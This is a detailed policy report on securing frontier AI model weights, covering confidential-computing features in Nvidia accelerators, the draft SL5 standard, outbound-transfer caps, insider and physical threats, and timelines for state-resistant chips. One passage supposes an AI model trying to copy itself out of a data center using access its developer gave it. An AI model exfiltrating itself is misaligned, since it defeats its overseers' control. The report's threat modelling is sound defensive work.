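Rubin is harder to judge. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* on 27 August 2025 that the Rubin chips were "in fab". Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*, took this to mean that the designs were finished, or "taped out". Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to October 2025, but they may mean a later version of the GPU.

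The August date came almost 16 months after OpenAI's post. If Nvidia had started when the post appeared and matched the pace of OpenAI's own Jalapeño chip, which took five months for architecture and nine for logic design, it would have finished logic design in July 2025, shortly before that date. At the older pace, Rubin's logic design would have begun by February 2024, before the post appeared. Nvidia could still have made a late addition, as it did with the H100.

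Nvidia (2026) announced confidential computing across the whole Rubin rack on 5 January 2026. This is more simply explained as an extension of Nvidia's own earlier work than as a response to OpenAI's post. Nvidia calls it the third generation of the technology, and each new generation since Hopper has expanded encryption of the links between GPUs. None of OpenAI's three properties concerned those links.

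Rubin's real-time health checks look a little like the telemetry Ho asked for, but Blackwell already had a similar diagnostic engine in March 2024, and Nvidia promotes both as ways to keep machines running.

| Request | Matching Nvidia feature | Date of feature | Could the request have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a GPU's identity (OpenAI, May 2024) | H100 attestation | By July 2023 | No |
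| Weights encrypted until loaded (OpenAI, May 2024) | H100 encrypted transfers, with a trusted CPU | By July 2023 | No |
| Weights encrypted for chosen GPUs (OpenAI, May 2024) | None documented without a trusted CPU | – | – |
| Accelerator with its own TEE (Anthropic, June 2025) | H100 confidential mode | By July 2023 | No |
| Hardware kill switches (OpenAI, 2025) | None documented | – | – |
| Encrypted links (SL5 draft, March 2026) | Blackwell, then Rubin | March 2024, January 2026 | No |
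| Isolation controlled by the accelerator (SL5 draft, March 2026) | None announced | – | Too early to tell |
| Tamper protection around plaintext (SL5 draft, March 2026) | None announced | – | Too early to tell |

The changes most likely to have been responses to developers' requests are those that did not need a new chip. In autumn 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which is meant for frontier developers that run models in other companies' data centers. This is close to the need Clinton described, and Nvidia had more than two years after OpenAI's post, which was enough time to write the software.

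Nvidia has also changed how it markets the technology. In March 2024 it called Blackwell's encryption critical for "privacy-sensitive industries like healthcare and financial services", though it also mentioned protecting AI models. In January 2026 it said Rubin's version protects "the world's largest proprietary models". StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* links Rubin's encryption to growing concern among AI developers and other companies that run their own models on shared equipment. Nvidia evidently now sees model owners as customers for confidential computing, but it could have reached that view after designing the hardware.

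### Who could make a chipmaker listen

Large developers buy enough accelerators to matter to Nvidia. In June 2026 its chief executive named Anthropic and OpenAI among the early recipients of Vera Rubin, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. But a large order gives a buyer leverage only if it would buy elsewhere, and there is no public record of a developer turning down an accelerator because it lacked a security feature. In the nearest comparison, Microsoft and Google reportedly insist on Caliptra in the chips they buy, but it is unclear whether they have enforced this.

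AI developers' public comments on Nvidia's chips have been about performance and efficiency rather than security. OpenAI's Sam Altman praised Blackwell's performance when Nvidia announced it. In the Rubin announcement, he talked about computing power, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei talked about efficiency. Companies choose such quotations for publicity, so they are weak evidence of what the same people ask for in negotiations.

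A developer that designs its own chip does not have to persuade a supplier, and its other suppliers may cooperate more because it could stop buying from them. OpenAI's job advertisement *Hardware Platform Security Architect* seeks someone to help design secure silicon with its chip teams and manufacturing partners. The architect would also work with outside hardware vendors, so OpenAI has, or wants, a way to make requests to them privately. But OpenAI has published no confidential-computing features for Jalapeño, the chip it controls most.

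Cloud companies probably have the best-documented influence. Microsoft had worked with Nvidia on confidential GPUs since about 2020, long before any of these public requests. Cloud companies can combine demand from many customers, most of whom want to protect their data. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026), for example, presents Google Cloud's latest confidential-computing products as a way to protect sensitive data used with AI. A cloud company has less reason to press for a feature that only a few frontier developers need, especially if it would lock out the company's own staff. Even so, Google has said it might add confidential computing to its TPUs if demand grew, and Anthropic, which uses TPUs, could add to that demand.

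Customers who pay for privacy may fund much of the hardware that protects model weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* favours protecting users' messages and weights within the same boundary, and gives a roughly 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. If they do, they will have a commercial reason to buy accelerators with attestation and encrypted links. Privacy customers have so far accepted systems that rely on a trusted CPU, so they may not fund the rest of the SL5 list.

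### Requests made in private

Developers may have made private requests before their public ones. OpenAI, for example, may have put its requests to Nvidia long before it published them. To influence Blackwell from the start of logic design, it would have had to ask by about mid-2022, before the launch of ChatGPT that November greatly increased its need for accelerators. Microsoft is more likely to have pressed Nvidia early, because it was already running OpenAI's models in its cloud. It could have passed on OpenAI's requests, but there is no public evidence that it did.

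Chipmakers may also have seen parts of the SL5 Standard before March 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers alongside AI developers on the group's executive track, without naming the companies. The task force began work in March 2025, about five months before Nvidia said Rubin's chips were in fab. That was probably too late for a major change to Rubin, but Nvidia could still have changed a later generation.

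Contracts and product roadmaps would show who asked for what, but they are confidential. The timing of future chips may provide better evidence. If a developer wrote the SL5 clauses into a contract in March 2026, when the draft came out, accelerators with those features would first enter use between June 2028 and October 2030, based on the two schedules worked out earlier for a new security feature. If a chipmaker delivers accelerator-controlled isolation or tamper protection well before June 2028, it probably decided to do so before the draft was published.

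## How developers protect weights until the hardware exists

By the schedule worked out earlier, a developer that asks for a better-protected accelerator today will wait at least 27 months. Until then it has to rely on software, approval procedures and guarded buildings. Most of these work with the accelerators it already has, and it can introduce many of them within months.

Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how quickly a developer can add protections. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the company decided to prepare stricter protections for its next leading model, and it activated them three months later with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these measures, which include more than 100 new security controls. The level, known as ASL-3, is part of Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's.

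Three months understates the work, because Anthropic had written about two-person approval in July 2023 and outside auditors had already reviewed an early design. The work also requires staff, and in May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles.

The task force behind the SL5 Standard wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to. To do that, developers would have to prepare the slow parts, such as shielded buildings and programmes for vetting staff, years ahead.

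### What each measure stands in for

| Measure | Hardware protection it stands in for | Why it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies of the weights | Encryption that makes a copy useless outside a TEE | Every copy in use is still readable |
| Narrow interfaces | An accelerator that releases answers but not its memory | Someone who controls the server can go around the interface |
| Approval by two people | A key server that checks attestation before releasing a key | Two people can collude, or an attacker can take over both accounts |
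| Signed code only | Boot checks and measurements by a root of trust | An administrator may be able to switch off a check that runs in software |
| Limits on outbound data | Memory isolation that keeps plaintext weights on the accelerator | Limits slow a theft and apply only to the network |
| Monitoring | Sensors that detect an intrusion and erase the keys | Someone has to notice and respond in time |
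| Guarded facilities | A tamper-resistant enclosure | Authorised staff can still reach the machines |

Developers have had to work to keep copies of weights in one place. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company had technical controls to stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, and only approved devices could log in to systems containing weights.

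The usual narrow interface is an API, through which a user sends requests and receives answers without touching the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights instead, Anthropic could not have cut them off.

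Anthropic's researchers do not always work through such an interface. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists possible security projects from February of that year, including a trial in which all research and training would go through APIs and a study of whether confidential computing could cover all model research and development. Anthropic chose neither, and instead built a prototype of an isolated working environment and a way to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights.

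An Anthropic employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a similar system in which GPT-4 also suggested narrower permissions than staff might otherwise request. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 Standard would enforce two-person approval with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

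Developers restrict the code that runs on staff computers and servers. Anthropic lets only pre-approved programs run on employees' devices. Its engineers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code, and some changes need extra reviews. OpenAI required several people to approve new infrastructure code before it was deployed.

Anthropic collects security logs in one place, searches them automatically for unusual activity and sets decoys for intruders. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's report of that month, monitoring after the event did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic (2026) aims to have comprehensive records of its critical development work by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems.

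Physical security has had less attention. Anthropic added goals for it in October 2026 because it was building more of its own data centers and using more bare-metal servers. The much stricter SL5 draft calls for windowless rooms with interlocking doors, a ban on wireless devices and at least two authorised people present at all times. Racks that hold the most sensitive models would need shielding that cuts the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion.

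OpenAI gives less detail about its recent practice. Its undated security statement for work with foreign governments mentions "hardware-backed security" and strict oversight of staff, but does not explain what the hardware does.

### How long a theft over the network would take

The size of the weights helps the defender only if outbound transfers are slow enough. If a model takes up S bytes and the outbound limit is r bytes per second, copying it out takes at least S/r seconds. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. At 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

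The table also shows the time for a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter, and how much text the same limit would allow, assuming about four bytes per token.

| Outbound limit | Full copy, 2 TB | Compressed copy, 0.5 TB | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 days | 14 hours | 2.5 million |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 5.8 days | 250,000 |
| 100 kB/s | 231 days | 58 days | 25,000 |
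| 10 kB/s | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 2,500 |

A developer should plan for the time it would take to steal compressed weights, because a thief might accept a slightly worse model to steal it four times as fast. The thief would have to compress the weights before sending them, which means running a large job inside the developer's systems without anyone noticing.

These times also apply only if the thief gets the whole allowance. If ordinary answers used 90 percent of a 100-kilobyte-per-second allowance, a full copy would take more than six years. But an attacker who controls the servers could hold back some answers or hide weights inside them, so developers can't rely on legitimate traffic to slow the theft.

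Legitimate traffic also limits how low a developer can set the cap. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, a cap of 100 kilobytes per second supports 500 users at once. That might be enough for a research group, but a popular chatbot would need far more. Serving the model from more sites doesn't solve this, because a thief with access to ten sites could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 23 days instead of 231.

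None of these figures apply to someone who carries the weights out of the building. A single portable drive can hold 2 terabytes.

Anthropic has not published its limit on outbound transfer speed. In 2025 it called its outbound controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to copy the weights out before being detected. Its February 2026 report describes its weights as several terabytes and claims only that the controls make a large theft slower and easier to detect. OpenAI's 2024 account describes restrictions on where data could go but does not mention a speed limit. A thief who controlled an approved destination could get around such restrictions.

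### The cap in the SL5 Standard

The SL5 draft puts the limit in hardware at the boundary of each Weight Enclave, the area where machines can read the weights. An intruder who controls every server inside still cannot raise the limit. Thiergart and colleagues want it to prevent theft even if nobody detects the attempt, whereas Anthropic's controls also depend on detection.

The draft doesn't set a specific limit and leaves each developer to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. For example, a limit of about 16 kilobytes per second, or 4,000 tokens per second, would mean that even a compressed copy of the trillion-parameter model took a year to leave. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave. Otherwise, the draft requires other controls.

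Developers could reduce the amount of data leaving the enclave by moving systems that use a lot of that data inside it. They could also remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send out summaries instead of full results. Data that leaves the enclave would still be inside a larger network with no outside connections, so a thief would also need a way to get the data out of that network.

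The cap would make it hard to train one model at several sites. The sites need to exchange updates that can be as large as the model, and sending 2 terabytes at 100 kilobytes per second takes 231 days. Each enclave must be in a single building, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft gives a speculative example in which sites exchange training updates this way once a day. That would give couriers a legitimate reason to carry drives out of the building, so the encryption keys would need as much protection as the weights.

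In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had run workloads in prototype environments to measure lost productivity. It also planned to put some systems for running models into isolated environments "in the near future". The prototype did not focus on matching physical security.

### Attackers who can still get through

An administrator with full control of a server can read the weights from its memory without a colleague's approval. Anthropic excludes such "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop, and defines them as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An accelerator that blocks the host from its memory would help most, if the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights only after attestation. The H100's confidential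 mode offers part of this protection, but depends on the CPU's TEE.

Someone with physical access can tap a memory bus, take a drive or connect a cable that bypasses the outbound limit. The most useful hardware would be a tamper-resistant enclosure around every part that holds plaintext, along with encrypted links between accelerators. Guards can partly compensate for its absence. The SL5 draft requires them to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how secrets are stored in the room. A quick intruder could finish before they arrive. An authorised technician would not set off the alarm, so the draft also requires a second person in the room.

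A compromised supplier could deliver altered software, firmware or chips. A root of trust that rejects unsigned firmware would stop changes made by someone without the signing key, and attestation would reveal an unapproved version. Requiring the owner's signature too, as Caliptra does, helps if the attacker has the manufacturer's key. Developers cannot rely on any security feature on a chip that the attacker altered during manufacture. Their remaining defences are inspection, testing and using parts from different suppliers.

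Using different suppliers helps only if an attacker has to defeat all of them. The SL5 draft places two network encryption devices from different companies in series. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 percent. Buying accelerators from two companies increases the risk if each company's accelerators hold a complete copy of the weights, because an attacker then has to defeat only one of the two designs.

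### Estimates of current security

No public audit ranks the leading developers by RAND's security levels. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated, based on her contact with the companies, that most were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. Her estimate may be out of date.

Anthropic's description fits that range. ASL-3 aims to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. This roughly matches SL3, though SL3 also covers insiders with real access. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that stopping the most capable insiders and state attackers would take more security investment than it had yet made. The company's claims about its goals do not prove that its controls work.

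In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe developers' voluntary approaches as inconsistent, though they do not estimate current security levels. They expect self-regulation to provide the least security of the four policies they compare. They give their highest rating, which includes defence against states, only to government-enforced standards.

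### Whether better chips would make these controls unnecessary

The SL5 draft requires procedural controls alongside secure accelerators. These controls would be useful even if the accelerators worked perfectly, because a chip can check that a program was approved but not whether it should have been. An insider who can approve code without anyone else's review could approve a program that sends out the weights. A second reviewer might catch the program, and a limit on outbound data would slow the theft if the reviewer missed it.

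Developers also need to guard against people who misuse a model without obtaining its weights. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview used a working interface, and even a flawless accelerator would have processed their requests. Thiergart also wants developers to treat advanced AI models as possible insiders. A model that tried to copy itself out of a data center might use access its developer had given it, so the controls would have to limit what that access allows.

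Better hardware could let developers relax some security measures. If every accelerator hid model weights from the host and resisted physical attack, a developer might safely use more data centers and let more technicians work on the machines, but it would have less reason to relax its controls on who can approve code or release keys.

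## When accelerators that resist state attackers might be available

No chipmaker has announced an accelerator designed to withstand a top-priority operation by a major state. Researchers have published several estimates of when developers might reach that level of security, most of them for 2028 or 2029. These estimates concern whole organisations, data centers or research programmes, and none gives a date when a suitable chip will go on sale. On the schedules worked out earlier, a chipmaker that started in January 2027 would have such a chip in use sometime between April 2029 and August 2031, provided the chip's features took no longer to design than memory encryption.

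### What the estimates predict

RAND (2024) wrote in mid-2024 that the measures needed to stop the most capable attackers might take a long time, for example five years, to develop and deploy. The three measures were physical limits on outbound data, isolated networks for training and research, and hardware that runs a model while hiding its weights, much as an HSM hides keys. Five years from mid-2024 is mid-2029, but RAND doubted that anyone would do the work without being asked, so the five years should be counted from when the work starts.

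In May 2025 Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, said the group wanted American developers to have the option of adopting SL5 within three years, or by May 2028. She thought they would need it in one to two years and that the effort was already about three years late. By March 2026 the target had become 2028 or 2029, according to the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues. Developers should by then be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The goal covers buildings, staff vetting, networks and suppliers as well as chips, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

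Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), the IFP essay that proposed government-owned secure data centers, calls for the White House to coordinate a national effort over two to three years. Nevo wants public research on AI hardware to reach at least Technology Readiness Level 5, the stage at which engineers have tested the main parts together in realistic conditions. A chipmaker would still have to turn the result into a product.

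*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks work on AI security by importance, drawing on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. It places confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. It calls on developers to "implement" confidential computing but on engineers to "design and build" the module, so the module had yet to be built in July 2026. In August 2026, RAND published its design for SL5 data centers that run finished models. It divides the system into separate parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction.

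| Source | Published | What should exist | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Mid-2024 | Secure inference hardware, isolated networks and data limits, all deployed | About five years after work starts |
| FlexHEG roadmap | April 2025 | Tamper-evident enclosures and guarantee processors on existing machines | April 2027 to April 2029, if easy to add |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | The option for American developers to adopt SL5 | By May 2028 |
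| Nevo | 2025 | Tested hardware components, pilot facilities and other government work | Two to three years of coordinated effort |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | The option to activate SL5 within six months | 2028 or 2029 |
| RAND | August 2026 | A facility that runs finished models | Possible with proven technology |

The similar dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the same people produced them. Nevo was the first author of RAND's 2024 report and a senior author of the 2026 agenda. The task force took its definition of SL5 from RAND and thanked Gekker, among others, in its draft.

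### Why RAND gave both one year and five

RAND's 2024 report seems to contradict itself. It lists confidential computing among urgent measures, most of which it considers feasible within about a year, but says that hardware to secure model weights could take about five. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with two of the report's authors, adds to the confusion by describing that hardware as a special application of confidential computing.

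The one-year claim is about developers adopting products that chipmakers and cloud companies were already preparing. RAND still warned that confidential computing would be harder than the other measures on the list and was not ready for production in mid-2024. The five-year claim is about a new kind of device. The H100's confidential mode does not meet that standard, because it relies on a trusted CPU and its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package.

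Events have roughly supported the one-year claim for small models, which developers could protect on Azure within a few months of RAND's report. Frontier developers waited longer, because Nvidia's support for eight linked Blackwell GPUs arrived as much as two years after the report. Those GPUs still do not meet RAND's SL4 condition on physical attacks.

### Working back from 2028 and 2029

The next table shows when a chipmaker must reach each stage for protected accelerators to be in use by the end of 2028 or 2029. It uses the earlier schedule's short case, which follows the pace of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, and its long case.

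| In use by | Case | Requirement agreed | Logic design begins | Tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2028 | Short | September 2026 | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| December 2028 | Long | May 2024 | May 2025 | May 2027 |
| December 2029 | Short | September 2027 | February 2028 | November 2028 |
| December 2029 | Long | May 2025 | May 2026 | May 2028 |

Accelerators built to a requirement that nobody had agreed on by September 2026 therefore could not be available in 2028, even at Jalapeño's pace. They could still be available by the end of 2029 at that pace, but not in the long case. Thiergart's original target of May 2028 would have required agreement by February 2026, a month before the task force published its accelerator requirements.

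These dates apply to companies that run their own machines. If cloud support took 21 months, as it did for Google's first confidential Blackwell service, a developer that rents machines would have needed an agreement by December 2025 to use the chip by the end of 2029.

A chipmaker could deliver these accelerators sooner than shown in the table if it has already added the features without announcing them, or if firmware and an added enclosure could bring existing chips up to the standard.

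The task force's six-month activation period is too short to obtain new chips, since fabrication alone takes about that long. Developers would need to have protected accelerators installed, or at least in storage, before they decided to activate SL5, which would mean paying for security features well before they needed them.

Nevo's programme would probably deliver chips later than 2029. If it began in January 2027, its research took two to three years to reach the intended stage, and a chipmaker started designing a product only after that, the first chips would enter use between April 2031 and August 2034. The chipmaker could save time by starting the architecture during the research, but it would risk building in a defence that later failed its tests.

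The need for repairs makes the 2029 target even harder to meet. If outsiders had a year to attack a chip, found a flaw in its circuits, and then waited 29 to 34 months for a corrected version, as customers did in the slow CPU cases, this would take 41 to 46 months in total. The original chip would have to have been in use by July 2026 for the corrected one to launch by the end of 2029. No chipmaker had announced an accelerator with the full set of SL5 features by then. A developer that meets the 2029 target will therefore probably rely on a first version that few outsiders have tested.

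The draft standard is mainly for developers close to fully automating AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even in the short case, a chip begun in January 2027 would enter use 13 months after that date.

### What could shorten the wait

Slow chipmakers would gain the most from AI-assisted design. If it cut logic design from two years to nine months, the long case would shrink by 15 months, and the agreement deadline for use by the end of 2029 would move from May 2025 to August 2026. A chipmaker already working at Jalapeño's pace would gain less, because it would need an agreement by June 2028 even if logic design took no time.

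A developer that designs its own accelerator and installs it in its own data centers could avoid the wait for cloud support. If that wait were as long as Google's was for Blackwell, avoiding it would save 21 months, more than AI assistance would save in the long case. OpenAI's third-generation chip was still in development in August 2026, so OpenAI may have had time to add security features.

Public funding could get companies to start developing this hardware sooner. Much of the four years between the Graviton prototype and the H100 seems to have passed before Nvidia decided to build the feature. IFP's essay argues that companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, a foreign state could plant a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime without affecting the developer's profits in peacetime. Spending heavily on security also puts a developer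 at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same. Nevo therefore wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund the hardware or develop it with companies.

An SL5 data center for finished models could open before an SL5 accelerator exists, because RAND's 2026 design relies on the whole facility to keep attackers away from the weights.

### What could lengthen it

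The schedules above assume that engineers know how to build the required features. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues listed protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. They also wanted designs flexible enough for different chips and network layouts, so a solution for one accelerator might not work for the next.

RAND's SL5 requirements would add work before tape-out. They include formal verification of key hardware, which means proving mathematically that a circuit behaves as specified. They also include defences against side-channel attacks, such as adding noise and keeping response times constant so that attackers learn nothing from delays. If engineers found late in the project that a circuit leaked information, they might have to repeat part of the physical design.

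Manufacturing could cause a longer delay. RAND would restrict SL5 hardware to parts that a developer makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) concluded that the United States was behind in making the most advanced chips. As long as foreign companies lead, the committee wrote, the Defense Department must choose between trusted chips and the most advanced ones. A government that insisted on trusted American production might have to accept a slower accelerator or wait for American factories to catch up.

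AI may also help attackers sooner than it helps chip designers. Nevo expects attackers to adopt new tools quickly, while defenders have to evaluate and approve them first. If AI made hardware flaws easier to find, chipmakers would need to check their designs more thoroughly before tape-out and might have to replace more chips afterwards.

### Whether any system can be made proof against a state

Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's examples give this view some support, since attackers have breached several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had strong reasons to invest in security. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, says foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. The public record probably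 understates the problem, because advanced intrusions often go undiscovered for years and governments keep many of them secret.

Sceptics can also doubt that developers would adopt strong enough security measures. Among SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts disagreed most about those that would harm productivity, collaboration or company culture. SL5 would require keeping weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. A company under commercial pressure might adopt a weaker version, and even perfectly secure accelerators would not compensate for that.

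RAND calls for eight independent layers of security in its SL5 benchmark. If an attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all eight would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. But real layers are rarely independent, and an attacker may find a way around several at once. RAND warns, for example, that strong protection against malicious software does not make up for weak protection against bribery or physical intrusion.

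Thiergart replies more modestly that developers can make an attack much more expensive even if they cannot rule it out. This is close to what SL5 means, since RAND's definition requires only a plausible claim that the defences would stop most top-priority operations. RAND also considered how much cost and risk attackers would accept when it rated the feasibility of each type of attack, so a defence that deters a state from trying counts as a success.

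Raising the cost of an attack matters most when a state would otherwise keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 41 percent. If better hardware reduces the chance per attempt to 2 percent, the chance over five attempts falls to about 10 percent. If the hardware also makes each attempt so expensive that the state can afford only one, the chance falls to 2 percent.

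The sceptics' best response is that states can reuse their attacks. RAND points out that once a state has paid to develop one, using it again may cost very little. An accelerator maker therefore has to worry most about flaws that affect every copy of a chip, like the one that exposed the attestation secret in AMD's Milan processors. A good tamper-resistant enclosure limits this reuse, because an attacker has to reach and open each one separately.

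It is hard to test from outside government how much an accelerator would hinder a state attacker. Nevo writes that commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced state techniques, and proposes that American intelligence and military agencies test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with previously unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. If the agencies tested early accelerator prototypes in the same way, chipmakers could correct some of the flaws they found before tape-out.
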